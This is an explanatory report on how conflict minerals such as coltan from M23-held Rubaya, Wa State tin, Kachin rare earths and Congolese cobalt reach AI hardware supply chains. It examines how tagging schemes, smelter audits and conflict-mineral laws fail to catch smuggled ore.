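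Each bag needs an ITSCI tag, whose unique number links the bag to a mine. Officials of the Rwanda Mines, Petroleum and Gas Board, the state regulator, are responsible for attaching the tags. ITSCI hands out tags every two weeks, based on how much ore it judges each mine could plausibly produce. The system fails if a mine gets more tags than it needs for its own ore, or if officials tag bags that didn't come from the mine.

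Four traders who sell Rubaya coltan to ITSCI members told Global Witness that their bags get ITSCI tags. One said the exporter's staff attach them, and "thus it becomes Rwandan coltan". Another said he phones the Rwandan mining authorities, who bring as many tags as he needs. A third said he collects his tags at Kibumba, on the Congolese side of the border, so his ore is labelled Rwandan while it is still in Congo.

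ITSCI (2026) denies that state agents can get unlimited tags and suggests that other schemes may be handing them out freely. It accepts that people can still misuse tags, and says it recorded 184 such incidents in 2025, 44 of them at its highest level of risk. In January it had given Global Witness a figure of 70 for the same year. The later number may include incidents that staff logged late or counted under a broader category. The number of incidents doesn't measure how many smuggled bags got through, because more vigilant staff would also report more incidents.

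ITSCI can limit the supply of tags, but it depends on Rwandan officials to use them properly. Their government taxes mineral exports and backs the group that holds the Rubaya mine. An official who refuses to tag a bag of ore from there therefore costs the treasury money, and nothing in the scheme's design offsets this incentive to tag it.

### Moving between schemes

Better Mining, run by the consultancy SLR, is ITSCI's main competitor in Rwanda and gained ground there in 2025. It also issues tags, and it told Global Witness that it vets new members, monitors sites, controls the supply of tags and hires an outside auditor. Unlike ITSCI, it doesn't publish the names of its members or the risks it finds.

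Suspension, ITSCI's main sanction, is weaker because exporters can work with a second scheme, Better Mining. ITSCI suspended Philbert Trading Minerals, one of the seven large exporters, in November 2025, and the company started working with Better Mining the same month. ITSCI also suspended a smaller exporter, Space Mining, seven months after that company had joined Better Mining. Sunrise Metal Company stopped exporting when ITSCI suspended it in April 2025. Better Off Equipment & Solutions, a new company with the same address in its corporate documents, then began selling to three of Sunrise's former customers. It also works with Better Mining.

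Better Mining denies tagging conflict-affected coltan and says Global Witness has no evidence that such ore entered its system. It also says it hasn't decided whether to admit Sunrise and has given it no tags. The timing of the moves shows that suspended exporters could turn to another scheme, but doesn't by itself show that they brought Congolese ore with them. However, two traders say they sold Rubaya coltan to Space Mining while that company was working with Better Mining.

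Smugglers can also get tags from a mine that uses both schemes, even if everyone running the schemes is honest. If the mine digs 10 tonnes a month and each scheme issues tags for 10 tonnes, the owner has tags for 20 tonnes and can sell the spare half to smugglers. Neither scheme's own records would show anything odd. In a statement on Rwanda's mineral exports in 2025, ITSCI says it stopped giving tags to several mining companies that used more than one service until they agreed to better controls.

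### From Kigali to the smelter

Exporters in Kigali often mix smuggled coltan with local ore. A laboratory then measures how much tantalum each lot contains, which gives a hint about the ore's origin. Global Witness saw one result above 41 per cent from Alex Stewart International, a testing firm that has worked in Rwanda for 20 years. Rwandan coltan typically contains much less tantalum. A high result doesn't prove smuggling on its own, but it is a reason to ask which mine the ore came from. The firm said it was unable to comment.

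Trucks take the ore to the ports of Dar es Salaam or Mombasa. On paper, the buyer is often a trading company in the United Arab Emirates, Hong Kong or Luxembourg, which sells it on to a smelter. Traders should check their suppliers, and some say they visit sites and review documents. These checks mean little when the supplier and the trader share owners or managers. Boss Mining Solution, for example, sells almost all of its coltan to Novacore, an Emirati company whose managing director is one of Boss's owners. Novacore told Global Witness that it had visited Boss in Kigali and "found no anomalies".

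The extra sale also makes the ore harder to trace. A shipment from Dar es Salaam to China may contain ore from Rwanda, Congo or both, and customs records don't always show which. Industry sources told Global Witness that obscuring the supply chain is a likely reason for using a related trader. A related company abroad can also be useful for tax or banking, so using one isn't proof of smuggling by itself.

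### What a smelter's audit can detect

Six of the eight smelters that Global Witness identified are in China. The others are Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Kazakhstan, owned by the state nuclear company, and Taniobis in Thailand, which says it stopped buying from Congo and Rwanda at the end of 2023. All eight took part in the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process, an audit programme run by an industry body, the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI). Assessors visit a smelter and examine how it chooses suppliers, what records it keeps and how it responds to risk. They review hundreds or thousands of transactions, depending on the plant, according to *RMI Statement Regarding Global Witness Report on Coltan* (2026).

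If a smelter buys from a high-risk area, it must also judge whether the mines named in its records could have produced the ore, and the assessor reviews that judgement. The trouble is that the smelter knows only what it bought itself. Call the mine's real capacity C, and the amounts that different smelters buy in its name x₁, x₂ and so on. Each audit can test whether

x₁ ≤ C

while the test that would expose smuggling is

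x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + … ≤ C

Suppose a mine can dig 10 tonnes a month, and five smelters each buy 6 tonnes a month that supposedly came from it. Each smelter's assessor sees 6 tonnes from a mine that can produce 10, finds nothing wrong, and passes the smelter. But the five purchases total 30 tonnes, so at least 20 came from somewhere else.

Someone with the mine's total sales could find this in an afternoon, but the Rwandan government doesn't publish output by mine. ITSCI has the figures for its own tags but refused to give them to Global Witness, saying that international guidance on mineral due diligence protects their confidentiality. The Responsible Minerals Initiative audits all eight smelters and could in principle add up their purchases, though it would miss ore that went to plants outside the programme. The initiative says it has begun to discuss how to use wider trade data in its work.

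Some evidence suggests that the audits miss more than this. The public audit reports for two of the Chinese smelters, Jiujiang Jinxin and Ximei Resources, indicate that neither buys from high-risk areas, but trade data show both buying Rwandan coltan during the audit period. The Responsible Minerals Initiative argues that trade data can't show when ore was mined or how long it was stored. It told Global Witness that at least one shipment spent over a year in a warehouse before reaching the smelter, but wouldn't say which one. Such delays could well explain a few mismatches, but they are a less convincing explanation for a smelter that bought regularly over two years.

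The Responsible Minerals Initiative has also tightened its guidance and training for assessors over the past three years. But its audit was never meant to be a guarantee. A disclaimer in its 2017 standard for tin and tantalum, quoted by ITSCI, reads "nor does it determine that material at the auditee is conflict-free". ITSCI says the same of its own tags, which it regards as information to help companies judge risk. Customers nonetheless treat the audits and tags as assurance. When Global Witness asked Samsung about tantalum from Ningxia Orient Tantalum Industry, a state-owned Chinese smelter, Samsung replied that it had no concerns and pointed to the smelter's audit.

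### The test Rwanda hasn't applied

A laboratory could check where a bag of ore came from without relying on paperwork, as long as the ore hasn't been smelted. Germany developed a method for this called the analytical fingerprint. Coltan grains from the same deposit tend to contain similar traces of other elements. The laboratory scans a sample of grains to identify the minerals, then fires a laser at individual grains and measures the material that comes off, including the uranium and lead used to date them. It compares the spread of results with reference samples from the mine named on the tag.

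A laboratory can compare ore with samples from its stated mine and estimate how likely it is to have come from there. It can identify the true source only if it has samples from that source too. Because the test analyses individual grains, it can also reveal a blend, in which some grains match the stated mine and others don't. Rwanda and the Kivu provinces share much of their geology, so age alone doesn't separate their ores well.

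Rwanda has repeatedly refused to apply the test, according to an expert Global Witness interviewed, and has questioned its reliability. Global Witness says that specialists broadly accept the method, but that it has never served its purpose despite costing millions of dollars. A blind trial on bags of known origin would address reasonable doubts about a statistical test, and there is no sign that Rwanda has proposed one. It also opposed a smuggling inquiry by a regional body, the International Conference on the Great Lakes Region. Rwanda earns a lot from coltan, which gives the government a strong reason not to find out how much of it is Congolese.

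Private companies could do some of this themselves. Halcyon, an Emirati trader, and SOGECOM, a Congolese exporter, both say that fingerprinting supports their denials that they traded Rubaya ore in 2023. A smelter could also fingerprint samples from drums on arrival, but it would need reference samples from Rwandan mines, and the mine owners and the government control access to those.

A reliable test of where coltan was mined would make the dispute over boycotts much less heated, because buyers could reject Congolese ore and keep the rest. Global Witness wants companies to stop buying Rwandan coltan until M23 leaves Rubaya, unless they check its origin and grade before export. ITSCI calls this blanket disengagement and argues that it would punish real Rwandan miners. Avoiding both countries is also expensive, since Congo and Rwanda mined around 60 per cent of the world's tantalum in 2024,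 according to US Geological Survey figures cited by Swissinfo.

### How strong the evidence is

Global Witness has different evidence against each of the seven large exporters:

| Exporter | Basis for a link to Rubaya ore | Action by ITSCI | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanzamin | Four traders and an employee | Incidents up to the highest level, no suspension | None |
| African Panther Resources | Five traders | Suspended March 2025, reinstated after three months | Earlier denial |
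| Boss Mining Solution | UN experts and one trader | Incidents, no suspension | Owner denies it |
| Philbert Trading Minerals | Two smugglers | Suspended November 2025 | None |
| Sunrise Metal Company | Offer to buy from an undercover researcher | Suspended April 2025 | None |
| East Group Minerals | Incidents that may indicate smuggling | Incidents, no suspension reported | Its buyer denies it |
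| Tawotin | Alleged past smuggling | No suspension reported | Denial |

The case against Kanzamin is the strongest. Of its four traders, one sold to it shortly before M23 took the mines and three did so after. An employee confirmed the purchases, and Global Witness published a photograph of results from a small laboratory that the company reportedly runs in Rubaya. A company that buys only Rwandan ore would have no obvious reason to run a laboratory there.

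The evidence against Sunrise is the weakest of the five. When a researcher posing as a Rubaya trader offered it coltan, Sunrise agreed to buy and offered to help with the border crossing. This shows that Sunrise was willing to buy smuggled coltan, and probably had experience doing so, but not that it completed a purchase. Global Witness lists Sunrise among the companies for which it has direct evidence, but elsewhere in its report says only that it suspects the company.

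The difference matters further along the chain, because the allegation against Ningxia Orient depends on Sunrise. Global Witness concludes that four of the eight smelters have probably processed conflict coltan from Rubaya, and the evidence for each is uneven:

- Ningxia Orient bought large quantities from Sunrise. It denies buying conflict material.
- Jiujiang Tanbre bought from Sunrise, and also received ore from Traxys, the Luxembourg trader that took nearly all of African Panther's coltan. Global Witness describes those Traxys shipments as only "possibly bought in Rwanda". Tanbre denies the allegation, and Traxys says that the mineralogy of its ore differed from Congolese ore.
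- Jiujiang Jinxin bought from Sunrise and from Boss through Novacore. It denies the allegation too.
- Ulba bought from East Rise Corporation, a Hong Kong trader that the US Treasury sanctioned in August 2025 for dealing in conflict minerals. Ulba confirms the purchases but denies a link to conflict, and says that it stopped buying from the region in May 2024.

ITSCI, Better Mining, the Responsible Minerals Initiative and Halcyon all object that Global Witness hasn't traced a single shipment from Rubaya to a smelter. They are right, and the investigation doesn't show which drums held smuggled ore. But the records that could settle the question, such as each mine's output and the transactions behind each tag, belong to the schemes and companies raising the objection. Their objection would be more convincing if they released those records.

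### What Rwanda's exports show

Trade statistics can help check the traders' accounts, because any ore that Rwanda exports but didn't mine must have come from another country. The figures below are in tonnes of coltan. The first row comes from Rwanda's central bank, the second from ITSCI and the last from trade data reported by the importing countries.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
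| Exports declared by Rwanda | 1,046 | 1,305 | 2,070 | 2,384 | 2,743 |
| Exports with ITSCI tags | – | – | 2,021 | 2,354 | 2,038 |
| Imports that other countries recorded from Rwanda | – | – | – | 2,909 | 3,264 |

Declared exports rose most in 2023, by 765 tonnes, before M23 held the Rubaya mines, then by 314 tonnes in 2024 and 359 in 2025. Global Witness attributes the whole increase since 2021 to smuggling. ITSCI objects that 2021 is a poor starting point, because Covid was still holding back mining, and has called the growth in 2024 normal variation. Neither explanation accounts for 2023 very well on its own. Smuggling was already heavy that year, so M23's arrival may have changed who taxed the ore more than how much of it went to Rwanda.

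In 2025 the ore began to leave by other routes. ITSCI's tagged exports fell by 316 tonnes while imports from Rwanda rose by 355, so imports exceeded tagged exports by 1,226 tonnes. Rwanda declared about 700 of those tonnes as exports, but ITSCI had not tagged them. The other 500 or so appear in the importers' records but not in Rwanda's. Shipping delays and reporting errors can cause differences like this, but this one was nearly the same size in 2024, which looks more like a steady undeclared trade. The split is approximate because ITSCI, citing the same central bank, gives a smaller rise in declared exports for 2025.

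ITSCI argues that because its tonnage fell, the extra ore smuggled in 2025 must have gone elsewhere. The argument holds for the increase, but it doesn't show that the 2,038 tonnes ITSCI did tag were Rwandan, because Congolese ore can be tagged as the output of a Rwandan mine that never dug it. ITSCI also denies that it is the dominant scheme in Rwanda. This is fair for tin and tungsten, where it tagged less than half of 2025 exports, but it still tagged about three-quarters of the coltan that Rwanda declared.

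In July 2025, UN experts reported that the Rwanda Development Board's claim of 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes of annual tin, tantalum and tungsten ore output conflicted with data from Rwanda's own statistics institute, geological studies and ITSCI's records, according to *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at 'unprecedented levels', UN says*. The experts thought the claim was too high and served to disguise smuggled ore. Even the claimed output is well below the 13,295 tonnes of these minerals that Rwanda exported in 2025. Output may have grown since the board made its claim, but it would have had to grow by about half to match those exports.

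Rwanda attributes the growth of its mining sector to investment and high prices. Its government spokesperson, Yolande Makolo, told reporters that the country has "a regulated and formalized mining sector", unlike eastern Congo. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that mining and quarrying grew by 20 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, and that the mining board gave much of the credit to record prices for strategic minerals. But high prices encourage smuggling at least as much as mining, so we can't tell from growth in a year of record prices which side of the border the ore came from.

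If smuggling from Rubaya continued at the UN's estimated rate for a full year, it would equal about 44 per cent of the world's coltan imports from Rwanda in 2025. That is probably the best figure for how much of Rwanda's coltan comes from Rubaya, but it is very uncertain. Air Freight News' *Congo rebels muddy minerals market* gave a much lower minimum of 150 tonnes for 2024, though Global Witness thinks smuggling has grown since.

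### A smelter's name in an AI company's filing

Smelters sell tantalum powder and wire to capacitor makers, about five of which dominate the market. None of these companies can test the metal for origin, so they can only question suppliers and look up a smelter's audit status. Server makers and brands, one or more steps further down the supply chain, rely on the same audit.

Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all report smelters in their supply chains that Global Witness links to Rubaya. These lists usually rest on suppliers' questionnaires, so a smelter's listing is good evidence that some supplier, perhaps several steps removed, reported using it. Because the company knows the smelter's name, it can ask the smelter where it buys its ore, or press its capacitor makers to use a different one.

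A smelter's appearance in a company's filing doesn't show that its metal is in any particular product. Suppliers often report smelters for their whole business, so a company may list one whose tantalum went into another customer's parts. The filings also don't separate AI hardware from other products. Microsoft's entry could come from its game consoles, and Amazon's from its speakers or e-readers. Nvidia's business is much more focused on AI, but the laboratory that dissolved an A100 card found no tantalum in it, so the metal may be elsewhere in the server or in another product.

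A smelter's name in a company's filing doesn't show whether the metal came from Rubaya, because smelters blend ore from several countries. If a smelter gets a fifth of its tantalum from Rwandan ore, and 44 per cent of that ore is really from Rubaya, then on average about 9 per cent of its metal would be conflict tantalum. A company that buys thousands of capacitors containing that metal can be nearly certain that some of it came through M23's roadblocks, but no one could identify which capacitors contain it. If the smelter bought no Rwandan ore that year, the share from this route would be zero, but the entry in the filing would be the same.

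None of the three companies answered Global Witness before it published. Amazon (2026) responded in July through the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which collects company replies to such allegations. Apple did answer Global Witness. It had told its suppliers to make sure their smelters stopped buying tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from Congo and Rwanda, because it doubted that industry schemes could still do the necessary checks. But Apple stopped listing its smelters in its 2024 filing, so outsiders can no longer check which plants it uses.

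## Tin, rare earths and cobalt from Myanmar and Congo

Smugglers falsify the origin of Rubaya coltan because some buyers would refuse it if they knew where it came from. Tin from Myanmar's Wa State doesn't need a false record, because the Chinese smelters across the border buy it knowing which mine it comes from and which army controls the mine. Their supply problems began in 2023, when that army stopped the mining.

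### The mine that one army closed

The Man Maw mine lies in an enclave that the United Wa State Army (UWSA) runs as a small state. The UWSA has more than 20,000 fighters and has kept a ceasefire with Myanmar's military since 1989. The United States has sanctioned it since 2003 for drug trafficking. According to *Tin*, a study by the conflict research organisation Crisis Group, the long truce made the mine's output predictable, and buyers came to depend on it. Myanmar became the world's third-largest tin producer, after China and Indonesia, and in its peak years supplied over 90 per cent of China's tin ore imports.

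Myanmar still supplied 77 per cent of China's imported tin ore in 2022, and Wa State accounted for over 70 per cent of Myanmar's output, according to *Tin price rises on confirmation of mining ban in Myanmar*. If Wa ore made up the same share of exports as of output, more than half of China's imported tin ore came from territory controlled by one armed group.

On 17 April 2023 the Wa authorities announced that mining would stop, ostensibly to audit the remaining ore. The tin price on the London Metal Exchange immediately jumped by more than 10 per cent, although the mines kept working until August. When the International Tin Association, an industry body, confirmed the closure that month, the price rose only another 3 per cent, to $28,245 a tonne, presumably because traders had had months to prepare.

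People close to the UWSA gave Crisis Group a different reason for the closure. Senior Wa leaders controlled all seven companies that worked Man Maw. Around the time of the closure, these ageing leaders were handing over to a younger generation that included their sons, which reopened arguments about who got what share and how much went to the UWSA's treasury. This account rests on interviews, but it fits later events better than an audit does. In January 2024 the authorities let most other mining in Wa State resume but kept Man Maw shut, even though its investors had appealed to them a month earlier, citing financial difficulties, as the International Tin Association reported. When the authorities issued new permits in July 2025, they charged much higher fees.

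The UWSA has other sources of money, so its leaders could leave the mine idle while they argued. M23 could hardly do the same at Rubaya, because its income from the levy would stop if mining stopped.

Reopening Man Maw has been slow. Water has filled the deepest workings, which hold the richest ore, and in December 2025 pumping had stalled and tunnels had collapsed, according to SMM's *Myanmar Wa State Tin Ore Production Resumption Progress Bar Loading* (2025). In February 2026 the Wa authorities issued rules for sharing the cost of pumping among eleven mine entrances. By June Myanmar was again China's largest supplier of tin ore, with 37 per cent of imports. That figure overstates the recovery because Chinese customs counts tonnes of concentrate, and the concentrate now contains less tin.

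### Four weeks without Bisie

Congo's Bisie mine, in the Walikale territory of North Kivu, has little in common with Man Maw. Alphamin, a company listed in Toronto and Johannesburg, runs it with machinery and publishes its output, which was 17,300 tonnes in 2024, around 6 per cent of the world's mined tin. In March 2025 M23 took the town of Walikale and openly threatened the mine, according to *Alphamin to resume Congo tin mine, shares rally*. Alphamin stopped work for about four weeks because of the threat, although M23 had not captured the mine.

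The mine reopened in April, as hopes rose for a deal between Congo and the United States. Sources told Reuters that the US government, during its talks with Congo and Rwanda, had asked M23 to withdraw 150 kilometres from the mine. Alphamin's shares rose 25 per cent, and the tin price fell to a two-month low. The reopening probably explains only part of that fall, because the United States had announced sweeping tariffs a week earlier and other metal prices were falling too.

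At its 2024 rate of production, Bisie produces about 1,300 tonnes of tin in four weeks, less than 0.5 per cent of what the world mines in a year. The halt mattered more than that share suggests because Man Maw was still closed. According to the International Tin Association's *Bisie output steady following operational restart*, the halt had worsened severe shortages of ore in Asia.

Bisie has since recovered completely, producing 18,576 tonnes in 2025, the most since it opened in 2019. Alphamin forecast about 20,000 tonnes for 2026. In one quarter after the restart, the company spent about $16,500 to produce each tonne and sold it for $32,512. But it reported more and more security incidents near the boundary with Masisi, the territory where M23 holds Rubaya, so the mine's output depends on M23 staying where it is.

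Alphamin has agreed to send up to 3,600 tonnes of Bisie tin a year to Nathan Trotter, which is finishing a smelter in the United States, according to MiningMX's *Alphamin strikes deal to supply new US smelter with Bisie tin* (2026). Alphamin, now majority-owned by the Emirati investment group International Resource Holding, presents the sale as consistent with Pax Silica, an American-led programme to secure minerals and technology. The smelter will reduce the buyers' dependence on Asian refining, but the tin will still have to travel the road past M23.

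### Does AI move the tin price?

Tin reached a record of more than $53,000 a tonne in January 2026, which Crisis Group links to the data centre boom. Every server has tin in its solder, but very little. If a server holds 220 grams per accelerator (the 20 grams found in an A100 card, plus 200 grams in other parts), the servers for ten million accelerators would need about 2,200 tonnes, less than 1 per cent of what the world mines each year.

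An already short market can react strongly to 2,200 tonnes, since Bisie's closure removed even less. AI may therefore have added to the price, but the missing ore from Man Maw is a larger and better documented cause. Investors also affect the price. The column *Tin market still beholden to the fortunes of Myanmar mine* described how uncertainty over the mine had brought investment funds back into tin. Investors can also leave quickly. Tin fell from $51,017 a tonne on 26 October 2026 to $41,070 on 1 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *伦敦基本金属多数上涨，LME期锡涨1.84%* (2026), a Chinese market report, and its earlier bulletins. Copper fell 14 per cent over the same weeks, so tin's drop probably had more to do with sentiment across metal markets than with either mine.

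The price of tin would barely affect AI companies, because at $41,070 a tonne, the tin in an A100 card costs about 83 cents. A shortage could hurt them only if no solder were available at any price, and long before then they could outbid the makers of cheap electronics and tin cans. Crisis Group reports that the 2023 closure raised costs for electronics and chip manufacturers, but does not describe any factory having to stop production.

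### Rare earths washed out of hillsides

Kachin State, further north along the same border, supplies two heavy rare earths, dysprosium and terbium. Manufacturers add small amounts of them to neodymium magnets so that the magnets keep their strength in the heat of a car motor or a missile. Myanmar and China together mine about 83 per cent of the heavy rare earths used in magnets, according to IEA data cited by S&P Global. The Kachin mining belt alone produces roughly half of the world's heavy rare earths, according to *Myanmar armed groups disrupt China rare earth trade, sparking regional scramble*, a Reuters report carried by the Burmese broadcaster DVB.

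The rare earths cling to clay grains inside the hills. Workers inject a solution of ammonium sulphate, a common fertiliser, into the slope instead of digging the clay out. The ammonium replaces the rare earths on the clay, and the liquid carries the metals downhill into collection ponds. Workers then add chemicals that make the rare earths settle out as a solid, which trucks take to China. The method, called in situ leaching, is cheap and needs few machines. But any liquid that misses the ponds ends up in groundwater and streams, and soaking a steep slope can make it collapse.

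China used to get most of its heavy rare earths from clay in its southern provinces. It tightened environmental rules in the early 2010s, and in 2016 Jiangxi province closed many of its mines. Crisis Group's *Rare earths* describes how the mining then moved across the border into Myanmar, where the armed group in charge imposed few or no safeguards. Myanmar's exports of these rare earths to China grew from about $1.5 million in 2014 to around $780 million in 2021. Crisis Group used software to identify mines in satellite images and found that their area in Kachin more than doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 3,565 hectares.

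Until 2024 a Border Guard Force allied with Myanmar's military controlled most of these mines. That October, the Kachin Independence Army (KIA) began taking the mining belt from it. The KIA is the armed wing of the Kachin Independence Organisation (KIO), one of the country's oldest rebel movements. According to DVB, the KIA raised taxes on the miners and held back production. China closed the border to the rare earths and to supplies for the mines. Between late September 2024 and 24 March 2025 the Chinese price of terbium oxide rose 21.9 per cent, according to a Reuters report republished by Fidelity. The price of dysprosium, which comes largely from the same hills, fell 3.2 per cent because demand for it was lower.

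The KIO and China each had leverage over the other. The KIO sells to Chinese refiners and needs supplies from China to keep mining. More rare earths are now refined in the United States and Malaysia, according to the IEA, but the trucks from Pangwa go to China. China got nearly half of its imported heavy rare earth materials from Myanmar in early 2025, according to Han, Naing and colleagues at Reuters. China soon relented, let a reduced flow through for much of 2025, and had fully reopened the trade by late October. Crisis Group believes the minerals are partly why China has pressed the KIO less hard than two other armed groups, which ended up in ceasefires with the military.

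China has also found other sources. Han and colleagues reported that a Chinese-backed militia was guarding new rare earth mines in eastern Myanmar, and Crisis Group found that the mined area in Shan State tripled between 2024 and 2025. The Kachin mines could change hands again. The KIO's spokesperson said in Burma News International's *Intensified attacks on Kachin State rare-earth sites amid junta's 100-day military initiative* that Myanmar's army has stepped up its attempts to recapture them.

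The best evidence of pollution comes from downstream of the Shan mines. Thai authorities have repeatedly found arsenic in rivers that flow out of Myanmar, and monitors have detected pollutants crossing into Laos. Researchers blame much of the recent contamination on the growth of mining in eastern Shan State, but gold is also mined there, and the measurements don't show how much of the contamination comes from gold mining. *How war in Myanmar is driving a deadly rare earth mining boom* (Fishbein and Naw, 2026) describes a secretive industry in Kachin that pollutes communities and endangers its workers.

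The KIO has since issued 14 rules that require Chinese mining companies to restore the land and protect workers, according to Burma News International's *KIO Imposes 14-Point Environmental and Labor Rules on Chinese Rare-Earth Miners*. It may struggle to enforce them. Bangkok Tribune's *New regulation to curb RE mining impacts in EAO-controlled areas in Myanmar* reported that Seng Li, a Chiang Mai University researcher who studied how the Kachin mines are run, found poor enforcement of mining rules in areas that armed groups control. The KIO also needs taxes from the mines, and would lose revenue if it closed those that pollute streams.

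AI hardware has only a slight connection to rare earth mining in Kachin. The magnets in a server's fans and hard disks run much cooler than those in a car motor and probably need little dysprosium or terbium, if any. Crisis Group attributes the demand for Kachin's metals to electric cars, wind turbines and weapons. Buyers of AI hardware have more reason to worry about China's export controls, which apply to refined rare earths wherever they were mined.

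### Cobalt from pits and tunnels

Congo mined 76 per cent of the world's cobalt in 2024, nearly all of it in two southern provinces far from M23's territory, where no rebel army runs the mines. Chinese companies hold the majority stake in 15 of the 19 major copper-cobalt concessions. Hundreds of thousands of people also dig cobalt by hand, many of them inside those concessions, which makes the mining harder to govern.

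*Blood Batteries* (Kara, 2025) describes several points at which artisanal and industrial ore mix. Diggers sell sacks to traders or take them to roadside depots, mostly run by Chinese buyers, who post prices by weight and grade and don't ask who dug the ore. Mining company trucks collect the sacks, usually at the end of the day, and take them to processing plants, which combine the ore with the companies' own and turn it into crude cobalt hydroxide for export. Kara's researchers followed sacks along this route and took notes by hand because cameras would have drawn suspicion. Where people dig inside a company's concession, the ore mixes even earlier, and the company may report all of it as industrial.

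The OECD estimates that artisanal miners produce 20 to 30 per cent of Congo's cobalt, which would be 15 to 23 per cent of the world's supply. The true share could be higher, because company records often combine artisanal and industrial production.

The government has tried and failed to separate them. In 2019 it set up a state company with the sole right to buy artisanal cobalt, but the company's buying centre near the city of Kolwezi was still not working in the spring of 2025. That December the mines minister, Louis Watum, suspended artisanal mining in Kolwezi, which led to looting, vandalism and casualties, according to Global Voices' *Tensions high in DRC, the global cobalt capital, between artisanal miners* (2026). Watum had acknowledged a month earlier that there were too few official zones for artisanal miners, most of whom have nowhere legal to dig.

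Between November 2021 and November 2023 Kara's teams interviewed 1,431 artisanal miners. They earned an average of $3.28 for a day of about nine and a half hours, and women earned roughly half as much as men. Kara classed 9.2 per cent as child labourers and 36.8 per cent as forced labourers, using strict definitions for both. Miners counted as child labourers only if they were under 18, worked at least four hours a day and did not attend school. Including the working children who said they went to school would have almost doubled the figure. Miners counted as forced labourers only if they faced restricted movement, violence and threats, plus at least three other signs of coercion, such as withheld wages.

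These percentages describe the people interviewed, and applying them to all cobalt miners is risky. Local researchers and charities helped to choose the sites, and the teams interviewed people there who were willing to talk. Soldiers guarded Kasulo, a district of Kolwezi where 14,000 to 16,000 people dig, so the teams completed only 32 interviews there. The district's 9.4 per cent rate of child labour represents three children. Faber, Krause and Sánchez De La Sierra used a better method in an earlier survey of the same region. They listed 426 mining communities, picked 150 at random and surveyed 2,635 households, so their results can represent all the listed communities. Kara's work is more recent and gives much more detail about coercion, but it can't show whether child labour has risen or fallen.

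Deaths are much harder to measure. Kara describes Kasulo as having between one and two thousand hand-dug tunnels, some 60 metres deep, with no supports or ventilation. He thinks collapses there have probably buried more than a thousand people, but knows of no estimate. Most of the bodies stay underground, and one digger told the researchers that people don't talk about the deaths. Without a count of deaths and a reliable number of miners, nobody can calculate a death rate or tell whether any reform has lowered it.

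Buying only from industrial mines would avoid the tunnels but not the low pay. RAID, a British group that investigates corporate abuses, and a Congolese partner studied five large copper-cobalt mines and estimated that subcontractors employ 57 per cent of the workforce. Of the contract workers they interviewed in 2021 and 2022, 63 per cent earned much less than a living wage, then $402 a month. An artisanal miner earning $3.28 a day would make about $85 in 26 days of work.

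AI companies buy very little of this cobalt. The cobalt in 100,000 A100 cards would be worth about $59 at the late October 2026 price, which had recovered after Congo limited exports. Backup batteries can contain far more, but data centres can choose cobalt-free ones. Phone and electric car makers have much more influence over how Congo mines its cobalt.

### Gold, and how the metals compare

Gold is the easiest of these metals to smuggle because so much value fits into so little space. At $100 a gram, about its price in early 2025, a kilogram of gold is worth as much as 2.3 tonnes of coltan at $44 a kilogram. The coltan would fill about 45 sacks and need a truck, a border crossing and tags, while the gold would fit in a pocket. Anyone with a crucible and a torch can also melt gold from several mines into one bar, which can destroy the evidence of where it came from as early as the first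 town. Smugglers can also pass gold off as old jewellery. The trace of gold in an A100 card is worth about $4, more than the card's tin.

A reliable laboratory test of origin would expose smuggled coltan, but it would do little for the other metals. Chinese buyers of Wa tin and Kachin rare earths already know where the metals come from. With cobalt, a company with excavators and children with shovels may be mining the same deposit, and their ore would look identical.

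| Mineral and place | Who controls the mines | Who buys | Can buyers trace the origin? | Link to AI hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coltan, Rubaya | M23 | Traders, then smelters, mostly in China | Only by testing the ore before smelting, as tags are unreliable | Capacitors in servers, though none detected in an A100 |
| Tin, Wa State | United Wa State Army | Chinese smelters | Yes, as far as the smelter | Solder in every server, 20 grams in an A100 |
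| Tin, Bisie | Alphamin, with M23 nearby | Smelters, soon including one in the United States | Yes, as far as the smelter | Same as Wa tin |
| Heavy rare earths, Kachin | Kachin Independence Organisation | Chinese refiners | Yes, as far as the refinery | Probably tiny amounts in fan and disk magnets |
| Cobalt, southern Congo | Mining companies, mostly Chinese-owned, with artisanal miners on and around their land | Depots and mining companies, then mostly Chinese refiners | To the region, but not to the person who dug it | 0.017 grams in an A100, more in some backup batteries |

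## Conflict mineral laws and their effect on violence

American and European laws on conflict minerals cover four of the metals in a server: tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold (3TG). They leave out cobalt and the rare earths, although the US Secretary of State can add any mineral found to finance fighting in Congo or a neighbouring country. Both laws require due diligence, and companies follow a method that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) designed for this.

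### What the rules require

The OECD guidance has five steps:

1. The company adopts a policy on minerals from conflict areas, puts a senior person in charge of it and keeps records of its suppliers.
2. It looks for risks in its supply chain. An electronics maker traces its metal back to the smelter, and the smelter traces its ore back to the mine. If there are warning signs, somebody has to visit the mines and traders.
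3. It responds to the risks it finds by pressing the supplier to improve, suspending purchases or ending them.
4. Independent auditors check the due diligence of smelters and refiners.
5. The company reports publicly on its due diligence every year.

Under the model policy attached to the OECD guidance, a buyer should stop buying at once if it sees a reasonable risk that a supplier supports a rebel group or uses forced labour. If the problem is bribery or unpaid tax, the buyer can keep trading while the supplier fixes it, and should leave only if that fails. So the guidance does not tell companies to avoid Congo. It is voluntary, and the OECD cannot punish companies that ignore it.

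Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a US law of July 2010 that mostly deals with banks, made part of this compulsory. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, wrote the detailed rule in 2012, and companies first reported under it in 2014. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the process in *Conflict Minerals* (2024). A company first works out whether any product it makes, or hires others to make, needs any 3TG. If so, it makes a reasonable inquiry into whether the metals came from Congo or a country bordering it. If it has reason to believe they did, and that they aren't scrap, it has to investigate their source, find out whether they benefited armed groups, and file a longer report.

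The rule applies only to companies that file reports with the SEC. Nvidia has to comply because it hires other companies to make its chips, but an operator that only buys finished servers does not. A private company that designs its own accelerators generally does not have to comply until it sells shares to the public.

Section 1502 also sets no penalty for buying conflict minerals. A company that finds its purchases have supported the war only has to report it, as Kavanagh points out in *US conflict minerals law not reducing war in Congo, GAO says*. The company can get into legal trouble for a false filing, but honestly reporting such purchases would harm only its reputation.

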